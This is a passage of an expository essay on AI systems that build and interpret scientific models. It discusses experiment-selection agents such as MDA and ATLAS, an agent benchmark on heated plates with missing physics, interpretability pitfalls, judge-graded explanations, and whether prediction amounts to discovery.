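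The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that hundreds of models predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex about equally well. In a similar laboratory experiment, Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and their colleagues used the models to create series of images that should drive a neuron through 11 chosen firing rates, some far outside its usual range, and showed them to monkeys while recording. Models that had looked equivalent differed in how well they could control the neurons. Controlling a neuron is a harder test than predicting its response to a photograph, but a model may also fail because it handles strange images badly, and such a failure is weaker evidence of how the neuron responds to ordinary ones.

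### Model Discovery Agent

In these studies people had built the models beforehand. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, combines the choice of experiments with a language model that writes new candidates. The method, MDA for short, has the following loop:

1. MDA starts with a few measurements, a description of the system and a pool of candidate models. It fits each candidate's parameters and weights the candidate by its marginal likelihood, or an approximation to it.
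2. It checks whether the leading candidate predicts new results and fits the existing data well enough. If the error is too large, a language model proposes more candidates, using the data and, where available, the current pool and its errors. The program scores these and discards the weakest.
3. It looks for the experiment on which the weighted candidates disagree most.
4. It runs that experiment, adds the result to the data and starts again. When the budget runs out, it predicts the results of experiments that it has never run.

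The language model only proposes candidates. Conventional numerical programs fit and weight them and choose the experiment, so a persuasive description cannot raise a candidate's weight. This is similar to the population scoring in ModelSMC, except that ModelSMC uses a fixed set of recordings, while MDA can request another.

For the simpler problems, the weight comes from the Bayesian information criterion, a common shortcut:

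$$w_m \propto e^{-\mathrm{BIC}_m/2}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC}_m = k\ln n - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

*L̂* is the likelihood at the best fit, *k* is the number of adjustable parameters and *n* is the number of measurements. Each extra parameter divides the weight by √*n*. After 25 experiments, for example, a candidate with one more parameter than another has to make the data five times as probable to receive the same weight.

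MDA also replaces the exact information gain with a measure of disagreement that is easier to compute. The substitution is reasonable because, when the predictions μₘ differ by little compared with the noise σ, the gain (in natural units instead of bits) is roughly

$$\mathrm{EIG} \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_m w_m\,(\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2$$

where μ̄ is the weighted average prediction. The approximation breaks down when the gaps are large. Two models can never yield more than one bit, whereas the squared difference keeps growing, so a program that maximises disagreement may keep favouring an experiment because of one outlandish candidate.

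### What MDA managed on three simulated systems

Murphy tested the method on simulations of enzymes, diabetic patients and neurons, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model. In one baseline, used on all three, a language model received the data and predicted new results directly, without writing any equations. Murphy ran this baseline both with experiments the language model picked and with those MDA had picked.

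The enzyme benchmark, ChemBench, has 57 artificial reactions. The agent controls seven inputs, including concentrations, temperature and acidity, and has to find the law for the reaction rate. MDA started with three measurements and nine textbook mechanisms, plus up to 12 proposals from the language model, and chose 22 further experiments. It reached low errors with substantially fewer experiments than its main competitor, LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with a program that evolves formulas. That comparison covers 115 of the 171 attempted runs, because LLM-AutoSciLab could not be evaluated at every stage of the others.

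Three of the laws the two systems had found after 15 experiments show more clearly what success means here. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass.

| True law | MDA's error | LLM-AutoSciLab's error |
|---|---|---|
| Rate levels off as the substrate increases | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| The same, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Rate follows a power of the substrate concentration | 0.115 | 0.018 |

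On the second reaction, MDA passed with a formula that multiplied the true law by three extra factors, one each for a second substrate, the product and the acidity. None of these three affects the true rate. The fitted factors were presumably close to constant, so they barely affected the predictions, but a chemist who read the formula as a mechanism would look for three effects that do not exist. On the third reaction, MDA chose a law in which the rate levels off at high concentrations. At much lower concentrations, this law behaves like a power law, which probably explains why it was not ruled out sooner.

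GlucoseBench uses 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They come from a modified version of a simulator that the US drug regulator had accepted for testing insulin control before human trials. Each patient has 13 hidden quantities, and the agent receives only noisy glucose and insulin readings over six hours. After two initial sessions, MDA picked four more from 48 combinations of meal size, meal time, insulin dose and delay. It then had to forecast the same patient's response to 12 new combinations from the first 45 minutes of readings. MDA needed far fewer sessions than the direct predictions or two standard equation-fitting methods. One of its models had six hidden quantities, including a delayed effect of insulin and a lag in the sensor. This model is a useful simplification of the patient, but seven of the simulator's quantities have no separate counterpart in it.

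NeuronBench is closest to the Tübingen group's own work. It has six simulated neurons, five with non-standard mechanisms, and each experiment gives 20 noisy voltage readings. MDA began with two recordings and chose eight more from 90 patterns of injected current. The versions of MDA that allowed for random opening and closing of ion channels predicted much better than those that treated the cell as deterministic. For one neuron, the error was 0.38 with random channels and 7.41 without. All versions beat the direct predictions.

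These results are good evidence for the whole loop but weaker evidence for the choice of experiments by itself, because MDA also differs from its competitors in its starting models, fitting and proposals. In the neuron comparison, all the versions of MDA used the same recordings, so experimental design can't explain the large gap between them. Murphy compares the chosen experiments with random ones on ChemBench, but describes the outcome only as "some evidence" in favour of the chosen ones.

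Murphy also uses the word "discovery" carefully. The benchmarks score predictions for new experiments. They don't test whether MDA recovered the one true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can respond in the same way to the same interventions. A finite number of experiments narrows the set of possible explanations but may still leave more than one.

### ATLAS and the need for varied candidates

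*ATLAS* (Elteto, Daw and colleagues, 2026) more clearly isolates the benefit of choosing experiments. Its subjects are artificial learners that repeatedly pick between options and sometimes receive a reward. The ATLAS system must infer the learning rule from these choices. It found strong models of two standard rules with about a tenth as many experiments as random selection needed, and it also did better than experiments designed by experts.

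The rules are Q-learning and actor-critic. A Q-learner estimates the reward from each option. An actor-critic keeps a preference for each option and a separate estimate of the overall reward to expect. Under most reward schedules the two learners make similar choices. But if every option starts to give a reward every time, the Q-learner eventually rates them all equally and becomes indifferent, while the actor-critic stops changing its preferences once it expects the reward, and so keeps its early favourite. A random schedule would rarely separate the two this clearly. ATLAS treats the experiment as a grid of ones and zeros and searches for the grid on which its candidate models' predictions differ most.

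MDA has a language model write equations, whereas ATLAS trains small neural networks on the observed choices. Training pushes these "disentangled" networks to keep only a few separate internal variables, so that a researcher can study what each one does. Using networks makes ATLAS less dependent on mechanisms already in the literature, but a researcher then has to work out what the variables mean. MDA's candidates are equations that a scientist can read, including any superfluous factors. ATLAS has so far recovered rules that its creators already knew.

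*ATLAS* stresses that the networks turned out varied enough to support good experiments, a condition that is easy to overlook. Nearly all the ModelSMC neuron programs, for example, contained the same potassium current, so they predict the same kind of result when that current is blocked. A designer looking for the experiment that best separates these programs would have seen almost no value in blocking the current, and would have left the mechanism that most needed testing until last.

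### Slow, costly and forbidden experiments

MDA and ATLAS get their results from a simulator in seconds. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed solution at almost no cost. A biological test can take months, be expensive and still give only a partial answer, so an AI system has to learn from few, late and noisy results. They describe the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as still "often anecdotal", although laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. They propose that scientists decide which experiments to run while the AI tracks which results bear on which hypotheses.

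The ranking of experiments also depends on how much time, money and harm each one involves. If blocking a rat's kidneys yields half a bit of information and takes a day of surgery, while a urine sample yields a little less and takes ten minutes, the urine sample is the better choice. Researchers can account for these burdens by subtracting them from the value of the information, provided they can put both on the same scale, which is hard when an animal's life or a patient's safety is at stake.

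Some interventions are unethical or impossible. A doctor can't ethically disable a patient's kidneys to test a model, and nobody can change the amount of dark energy in the universe. Scientists then have to rely on other measurements, animal studies or natural experiments, and assume that the substitute resembles the real case. If the remaining models make the same predictions for every feasible experiment, no method of selection will separate them.

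### When every candidate is wrong

Expected information gain assumes that one of the candidates is right. Suppose that enzymes in the blood also break the drug down, and the true rates are 0.15 for the kidneys, 0.05 for the liver and 0.1 for the blood. The sum is still 0.3, so the healthy curve is unchanged. With the kidneys blocked, 35 per cent of the drug remains after seven hours. That is closer to the 25 per cent predicted by the "mostly liver" split than to the 50 per cent predicted by the other candidate. After ten animals, the odds in favour of "mostly liver" will typically exceed 200 to 1, even though the liver removes the least drug of the three routes.

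A predictive check would probably catch this. The average of ten readings has an error of about 3 percentage points, so a result of 35 is too far from 25 to be chance. MDA's second step relies on such a check. In one ChemBench run, it detected a problem after 6 experiments and again after 15, and the second time, one of the language model's new candidates sharply reduced the error. But the check only shows that something is missing, and the language model still has to propose enzymes in the blood as the missing factor.

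In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tested how well current AI agents handle this situation. They simulated plates of material that an agent heats on one side. The agent must report the plate's conductivity, its heat capacity and how fast it loses heat to the air, giving a range for each that it is 95 per cent sure contains the true value. It gets one experiment, can design four more, and has a simulator to fit to the results. In the hardest tasks, the simulator leaves out some of the physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the plate, and the agent has no correct alternative to choose.

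The scoring discourages both bluffing and vagueness. For a range from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*, all on a logarithmic scale, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = (u - l) + 40\,(l - y)_+ + 40\,(y - u)_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative amount counts as zero. Lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025 and a vague 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, but a confident 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

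Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. On the 38 tasks with missing physics, the share of ranges that contained the true value varied widely:

| Model | Default setting | Words written (tokens) | Best-scoring setting | Words written (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 20,800 | 99% | 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 3,300 | 100% | 19,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 3,500 | 97% | 47,200 |
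| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 2,700 | 89% | 86,100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 7,400 | 90% | 95,800 |

The other four models, three of them with downloadable weights, scored between 20 and 39 per cent at their default settings. Extra reasoning does not always lead to a high score, since Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per task and reached only 38 per cent.

Checking the agents' predictions would not have exposed the failures. Each agent also had to forecast a measurement with three times the permitted heating power and duration. The correct value fell within the range given by Astra and the current Claude models every time, even when they had the material's properties wrong. This is the clearest recent demonstration of the Tübingen researchers' point, because the same agent in the same task predicted the output correctly with the wrong parameters.

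The successful agents looked for conditions in which the faulty simulator was nearly right, rather than conditions in which rival explanations disagree. Expected information gain does not obviously recommend this. In one task, the conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator assumed it was constant. Opus heated the plate hard every time and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also ran experiments with so little heating that the temperature hardly changed, and reported the true value, 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have come close to this from its own results, since a straight line through its two fits gives 0.71 at zero heating.

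Weston and colleagues also tried giving the weaker agents advice. Telling them to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong made no difference. Describing Astra's strategy improved the scores of the three Claude 5.5 models by factors of 1.6 to 2.5, and a repeat on fresh tasks gave similar gains. But the share of correct ranges rose by at most seven percentage points, because the agents narrowed their ranges as their estimates improved. The strategy description helped most when following it mainly meant heating more gently. It did not help with the glued joint, where the agent has to compare temperatures at different depths.

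The benchmark covers one kind of experiment, and its "real" plates are simulations too, so the percentages may not apply to a biology laboratory. Its finding that measuring well and explaining well don't always go together is probably more general. Opus named the missing physics in 35 per cent of its attempts at the default setting, and even then nearly a quarter of its ranges missed the true value. When heat escaped through the sides of the plate, Astra's ranges contained the true value 85 per cent of the time, but it identified the cause in only one of 33 attempts.

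## Step three: interpreting the model, and whether discovery requires it

An engineer could use Astra's ranges for the heated plate without knowing that heat was escaping through its sides, but a physicist would learn almost nothing from them about where the heat went. Interpretation means turning numbers like these into an account of what happens in the system. Anthropic's guest authors discuss it under the heading "Lost in translation", in a post about how AI is starting to change the way scientists build and interpret models.

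A program can work perfectly and still give a scientist no insight. ModelSMC's simulators can be hundreds of lines long. A neuron simulator takes an injected current and returns a voltage, but a physiologist wants a statement about the cell that a colleague could check without running the program. To get one, someone must find the lines that produce the behaviour, match them to something in the cell, put the claim into physiologists' terms, and derive a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The M-type potassium current, which nearly all of ModelSMC's neuron programs contained, shows how much work this takes.

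### From a line of code to a potassium channel

To keep the arithmetic simple, we can add the current to the integrate-and-fire neuron instead of the full Hodgkin-Huxley model:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g\,(V-E) - g_M\,p\,(V-E_K) + I(t), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{p_\infty(V)-p}{\tau}$$

Here *p* is the share of M channels that are open. It moves towards a target, *p*∞, which rises with voltage, and gets most of the way there in a time τ of perhaps 200 milliseconds. *g*_M is the conductance when every M channel is open, and *E*_K, about −90 millivolts, is the voltage at which the potassium flow reverses. At 300 picoamperes the cell starts at 45 spikes a second, while the channels are still shut. If they open far enough to add 2 nanosiemens, the rate falls to 23.

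To find out whether these lines cause the slowdown, a modeller sets *g*_M to zero and runs the program again. The rate now stays at 45, which shows that they do cause it. Reading the code can't replace this test, because a program can contain an M current whose conductance is too small to have an effect. Wahl and colleagues relied mainly on reading. With a language model's help, they described the channels added by about 15 per cent of the 1,445 programs, merged the descriptions into a list of 11 types, and assigned every program to a type. They acknowledge that they have no good measure of how similar two programs are. Two simulators with different channel names may compute the same voltages, but sorting them by content would put them in separate groups.

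ModelSMC used seven numbers for each recording, none of which measures when the spikes occurred. A cell that slows from 45 spikes a second to 23 fires about 28 times in the first second, and so does a cell that fires steadily at 28. The search therefore never directly rewarded a program for reproducing the slowdown, yet the best program in the published example matched it better than the starting model did. This is evidence for the M current, because the program got something right that nobody had fitted. The evidence is modest, because the language model had already learned from the literature that cells of this kind usually have an M current.

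The next step is to match the lines of code to a part of the cell. The variable's name doesn't help, because the language model generated it. Physiologists named the M current after the muscarinic receptors that can switch it off, and in 1998 they traced it to channels built from two proteins, KCNQ2 and KCNQ3. But some other potassium channels open in response to calcium, which enters the cell during spikes. If those channels added the same 2 nanosiemens at the same pace, the simulated spikes would be identical. The code therefore supports only "a slow potassium current", and identifying that current as KCNQ requires evidence from outside the model.

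A physiologist's full claim might be that in regularly firing cells of the mouse cortex, firing slows during a long stimulus mainly because KCNQ channels open. This goes well beyond the program's result, that adding a slow potassium current improved the match to ten recordings. The claim specifies a type of cell, a protein and a cause, and because of the word "mainly", it would be false of a cell in which KCNQ channels caused only half of the slowing.

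Because the claim is so specific, an experiment can contradict it. A drug called XE991 blocks KCNQ channels. In the simplified neuron, the possible explanations predict the following spike rates:

| What slows the cell | At the start | After a second | After a second, with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCNQ channels only | 45 | 23 | 45 |
| Calcium-activated channels only | 45 | 23 | 23 |
| Half of the conductance from each | 45 | 23 | 36 |

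All three explanations give the same spike rates in the first two columns, so ordinary recordings could never distinguish between them. The figures for a real cell would differ from these, partly because the drug also changes the resting voltage, but a cell that slowed just as much with the drug as without it would refute the claim.

### Plausible explanations of nothing

A language model can draft all of this, including the sentence about KCNQ and the proposal to use XE991. The danger is that it can also write a convincing interpretation of a program that has nothing to do with the cell.

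In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested thousands of places without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 50,000 places and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 will seem to respond.

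Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on the inner workings of neural networks has the same problem. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether a unique explanation exists, because several accounts of how a network works may fit its behaviour.

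The same precautions would suit AI-written simulators. A researcher could fit programs to scrambled recordings and ask the language model to interpret those as well. If its account of the scrambled data were just as confident, its account of the real data would be weak evidence. The researcher could also replace the variable names with neutral ones before asking for an interpretation. If the language model still identified a slow, voltage-dependent potassium current, it would have inferred this from the equations rather than repeated what the label *I*_M implies.

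### Explaining the result to a novice

Another way to test an interpretation is to give it to someone who has not seen the data. In the benchmark BoxingGym, an AI agent acts as a scientist in a simulated world. It forms a theory, uses it to design an experiment, and revises it based on the results. After several rounds, the agent must explain its findings to a novice, another language model. Both then predict the results of new observations.

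Comparing the agent's prediction errors with the novice's helps to locate a failure. If both predict badly, the agent probably never understood the system. If the agent predicts well and the novice badly, the agent has learned something that it did not convey in its explanation. The comparison directly measures what is "lost in translation", regardless of how good the explanation sounds.

BoxingGym has ten simulated worlds based on published scientific models, such as one of predators and their prey. GPT-4o, one of the language models tested when the benchmark appeared in 2025, struggled both to choose experiments and to find a good model. Giving the agent an explicit statistical model did not reliably help. Current systems are much stronger, so the test's design is now more interesting than the scores.

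However, a novice can predict well from a wrong explanation. In the example of the cell with the leaky pipette, an agent might wrongly attribute the slow firing to a leakier membrane. A novice given that explanation would predict the firing rate correctly at 300 picoamperes but wrongly at 250. The test exposes a wrong mechanism only if some of the questions cover conditions where the right and wrong mechanisms lead to different predictions. The novice's own knowledge can also distort the test. A well-read novice who is told that the system is "a predator-prey model" can fill in most of the equations from memory, so some of the explanation's apparent success comes from what the novice already knew.

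### Asking a judge to score the explanation

In *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026) built MechSim, a system that explains the behaviour of existing simulators to decision-makers, such as health officials in an epidemic. They asked language models to grade the explanations instead of testing them through predictions.

MechSim first turns a simulator into a graph, with its variables as points and the processes that link them as arrows. An epidemic simulator might have an arrow from "infected" to "in hospital", for example. The system then runs the simulator, changes one parameter or assumption at a time, and measures the effect:

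$$\text{Sensitivity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid \phi=\phi_2\,] - \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \mid \phi=\phi_1\,]$$

Here φ is the part being changed, φ₁ and φ₂ are its two settings, and *y* is an outcome such as the peak number of infections. This is the same kind of test as setting *g*_M to zero. In one COVID-19 scenario, the transmission rate had an effect of 5.57 on the peak and the recovery rate an effect of 0.81. Such rankings depend on how far the researchers move each parameter, so they aren't a fixed order of importance.

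A language model then writes the explanation, following the arrows in the graph and citing published research. Another model checks that each claim follows a real path through the graph and agrees with the simulation results. These checks can establish that an explanation is true of the simulator, but they give much less assurance that the simulator accurately represents the epidemic.

Yang and colleagues compared MechSim with three other reasoning systems on simulators of COVID-19, measles and supply chains. They ran the systems with three language models, which gives nine comparisons for each criterion. The judges scored each explanation from 1 to 5.

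| Criterion | What the judges looked for | MechSim best or tied |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All four parts of the explanation are present | 7 of 9 |
| Mechanistic consistency | Each step follows an arrow in the graph | 9 of 9 |
| Scientific soundness | Research supports the claims | 9 of 9 |
| Faithfulness | The claims agree with the simulation results | 6 of 9 |

The criteria favour MechSim. An explanation counts as "complete" if it has the four parts that MechSim is prompted to write, and the graph that defines consistency also comes from MechSim. The published instructions to the judges also label each explanation with the name of the system that wrote it and put MechSim last. MechSim's lead is smallest on faithfulness, the criterion least tied to its format.

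Even a well-structured explanation can get the mechanism wrong. This happens in the example that Yang and colleagues present as representative, in which MechSim compares three epidemic simulators under a policy of closing schools and working from home. MechSim correctly identifies the only simulator that represents hospital patients. This is useful because that simulator predicts 12,400 patients for 3,000 beds, and a health official who relied on either of the others would have no warning of the shortage.

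MechSim's next claim is that severe cases among adults build up "at baseline rates" because the policy does not change the hospitalisation rate. But this rate is a share of the infected, so a policy that reduces infections also reduces admissions. If 2 per cent of infected people enter hospital each day, 100,000 infections lead to 2,000 daily admissions and 50,000 lead to 1,000. The simulator does not distinguish adults from children either. MechSim's output also treats the simulators' reduction in contacts between adults at work as an error, although the policy includes working from home. These errors are easy to miss because they are presented with arrows, symbols and citations.

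Another experiment gives better evidence because it does not rely on judges. Each system had to pick the three best policies from a list, and Yang and colleagues compared the picks with results from a more detailed simulator that stood in for reality. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82 per cent of MechSim's picks for COVID-19 were among the preferred policies, against 71 per cent for the next best system. For supply chains, the figures were 90 and 82 per cent. For measles, MechSim came second, with 61 per cent against 72. Examining a simulator's mechanisms therefore seems to help with decisions, although some of the gain may come from MechSim's extra simulation runs and literature searches.

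### Why prediction might fall short of discovery

All of this work is worthwhile only if a scientist needs an explanation. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that scientific discovery always requires one. They consider prediction necessary but not sufficient, because discovery means finding the mechanisms that generate the observations. Schölkopf and Macke are both affiliated with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, so some similarity between their views is unsurprising.

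They draw on an old example from the philosophy of science. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. Anyone can calculate either length exactly from the other. But only the pole explains the shadow, because sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, while nothing that happens to the shadow changes the pole. A system that had learned only to predict one length from the other could not represent this difference.

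Posner and colleagues propose that AI systems should store reusable mechanisms instead of one large rule for prediction. The Hodgkin-Huxley model already does something similar. Every current in it has the same form, a conductance multiplied by the difference between the voltage and a reversal voltage, and sodium, potassium and the leak each supply their own values. A modeller who adds an M current uses that form again. In a "mechanistic world model", as they call their design, training would look for variables and mechanisms that make this sum as small as possible:

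$$\Omega_p + \Omega_c + \sum_{e}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(e)$$

The first term penalises complicated variables and mechanisms, the second rewards reusing mechanisms across systems, and the last sums the prediction errors over all environments *e*.

The closed vessel with two populations shows why reusing mechanisms might help. With a suitable unit for the nutrient, both accounts of a single vessel need six numbers, so neither is simpler: direct harm needs four interaction strengths and two growth rates, and shared food needs five biological constants and the total nutrient. With ten vessels containing different amounts of nutrient, direct harm needs two new growth rates for every vessel, or 24 numbers in all, while shared food needs only a new nutrient total for each, or 15 in all. A preference for reusable mechanisms now favours shared food. This improvement depends on having vessels that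 differ in the right way, so the design still needs varied experiments.

Posner and colleagues doubt that researchers can train a network to make predictions and then extract the mechanism from it, because studying a network reveals how the network works, which may not be how the world works. Results so far are mixed. Inside a network trained on protein sequences, researchers found features that correspond to known binding sites. In networks trained on gene activity in single cells, they mostly found which genes are active together, rather than which genes control others. Networks of this type also did no better than simple methods at predicting what happens when an experimenter alters a gene.

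Building some structure into a network from the start can make it possible to extract a law from it. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws of motion into a network and trained it on real observations of the solar system. They then used a formula-searching program to recover the law of gravity from the network, and they also inferred the planets' masses. The network that Vafa's group trained on orbits without such constraints yielded only nonsensical formulas.

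No existing system has all the properties that Posner and colleagues ask for. Their comparison table gives mechanistic world models a tick in every column, but these models are still a plan, while the rows above cover working programs. They concede that large predictive models might acquire some of these properties through scale alone, but argue that designing for mechanisms would be a more direct route. This is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated.

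### When a reliable prediction is enough

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual counterexample. Its second version did so well in a 2020 competition that many biologists regarded the problem as largely solved. It has since predicted more than 200 million structures. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, considers it fair to say that this record justifies believing the next prediction, or at least treating it as an excellent approximation. A biologist designing a drug to fit a protein needs to know its correct shape, but not how the chain folded into it.

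Past success supports a model's next prediction only if the new case resembles the earlier ones. The neuron model with the wrong leak, for example, had a perfect record at 300 picoamperes. AlphaFold's record is much broader and includes blind tests on structures that experimenters had determined but not yet published. Even so, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues concluded in 2024 that its predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them.

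Mathematics offers a purer case of knowledge arriving before understanding. In September 2026, a system of about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that solutions of the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. A computer checked the proof in the formal language Lean. *Headlines and inside stories* (Schneider, 2026), an essay on understanding and trust, starts from this proof and was written while mathematicians were still working on it. The theorem was true whether or not anyone yet understood why. But science has no equivalent of Lean, because a computer can check that a conclusion follows from a simulator's equations but not that the equations describe a cell.

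Mechanistic models can be less accurate than statistical methods at forecasting epidemics. Yang and colleagues tested six mechanistic simulators on real COVID-19 data from the United States. The best of them had a normalised error of 0.847, compared with 0.484 for a constant forecast and 0.438 for ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past values without modelling infection. ARIMA is therefore the better choice for forecasting next month's figures. It cannot predict the effect of closing schools, because it does not represent schools or contacts, but the simulators' poor forecasts are a reason to distrust their predictions of that effect as well.

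People who think prediction is enough can also point to Newton. He gave a law for the strength of gravity but declined to say how one body pulls on another across empty space. If a discovery had to explain every underlying mechanism, one of the most celebrated discoveries in physics would not qualify. Posner and colleagues have a reasonable reply, because they count a law as a mechanism with an exceptionally broad scope. Newton's law applied to moons, comets and falling apples, and it could be used to predict what would happen if a planet had a different mass. On this view, a discovery has to identify something that stays the same when conditions change, but does not have to explain it.

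Other discoveries lacked even this much. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 without knowing what they were. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, and physicists didn't explain it until 1957. So the claim that discovery requires a mechanism is too strong. But both men had found phenomena that they could demonstrate without an explanation. A modeler who says that KCNQ channels slow a neuron is making a claim about a mechanism, and a good match to observations is not enough to support it. If the modeler offers the model only as a way to forecast spikes, it only has to forecast them accurately under the intended conditions.

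### Changing what counts as understanding

Some systems may not have a mechanism that a person could write down. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) argues that neuroscientists have been unable to explain many complex behaviours mechanistically, and may need a new concept of "understanding" to make sense of them. If an animal's decision depends on small contributions from a million neurons, a complete description of the causes would be no easier to follow than the brain itself.

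In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggested one alternative, which is to understand a brain by finding its rules of learning and development, without explaining what every connection does. A programmer needs fewer than a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, too many for anyone to comprehend. Lillicrap and Kording proposed that the brain's rules might likewise be much simpler than the connections they produce.

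The digital sphinx is a useful test of this idea. A short description of its training covers everything important about how it came to walk, but doesn't explain how a fly walks, because flies do not acquire their brains that way. A simple recipe explains a real system only if the system follows it. Under Lillicrap and Kording's proposal, scientists would therefore still have to match a model to reality, but they would match it to the process that produced the circuit rather than to the finished circuit. They would have to test that match with experiments on learning and development.

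Another option is to say that scientists understand a system when they can predict what would happen if they changed it, even if they need a computer to do so. This standard would exclude the sphinx, which cannot represent damage to a particular neuron in the fly's brain, but include a large model that correctly predicted the effects of many drugs and injuries, even if no one could summarise how. Many neuroscientists would feel that something was still missing, for practical as well as aesthetic reasons. A person who knows that KCNQ channels slow the cell can guess what a mutation in the KCNQ2 gene might do, or look for the same mechanism in the heart, while someone who can only query the model depends on it covering those cases.

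The one who understands may not have to be a person. Beisbart raises the possibility that AlphaFold 2 understands protein folding, and BoxingGym's novice is already a language model. An AI agent could in principle trace a behaviour to a channel, propose the experiment with XE991 and interpret the result without any physiologist following the argument. The experiment would be just as good a test, because whether the cell slows down under the drug does not depend on who predicted it. But physiologists would have to follow the reasoning before they could criticise it or build on it.

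### Who made the discovery

Understanding a result also does not settle who discovered it. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first discovery in molecular biology, a new enzyme system. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports an objection to AI companies presenting their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like the microscope. The objection is that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing collection of tools. Judging how independently Claude worked would require knowing who chose the problem, which databases and programs the agents used, and who tested the result in the laboratory. If another laboratory had already published a description of the same enzymes, that laboratory would have priority, even though the data and their interpretation would be just as sound.
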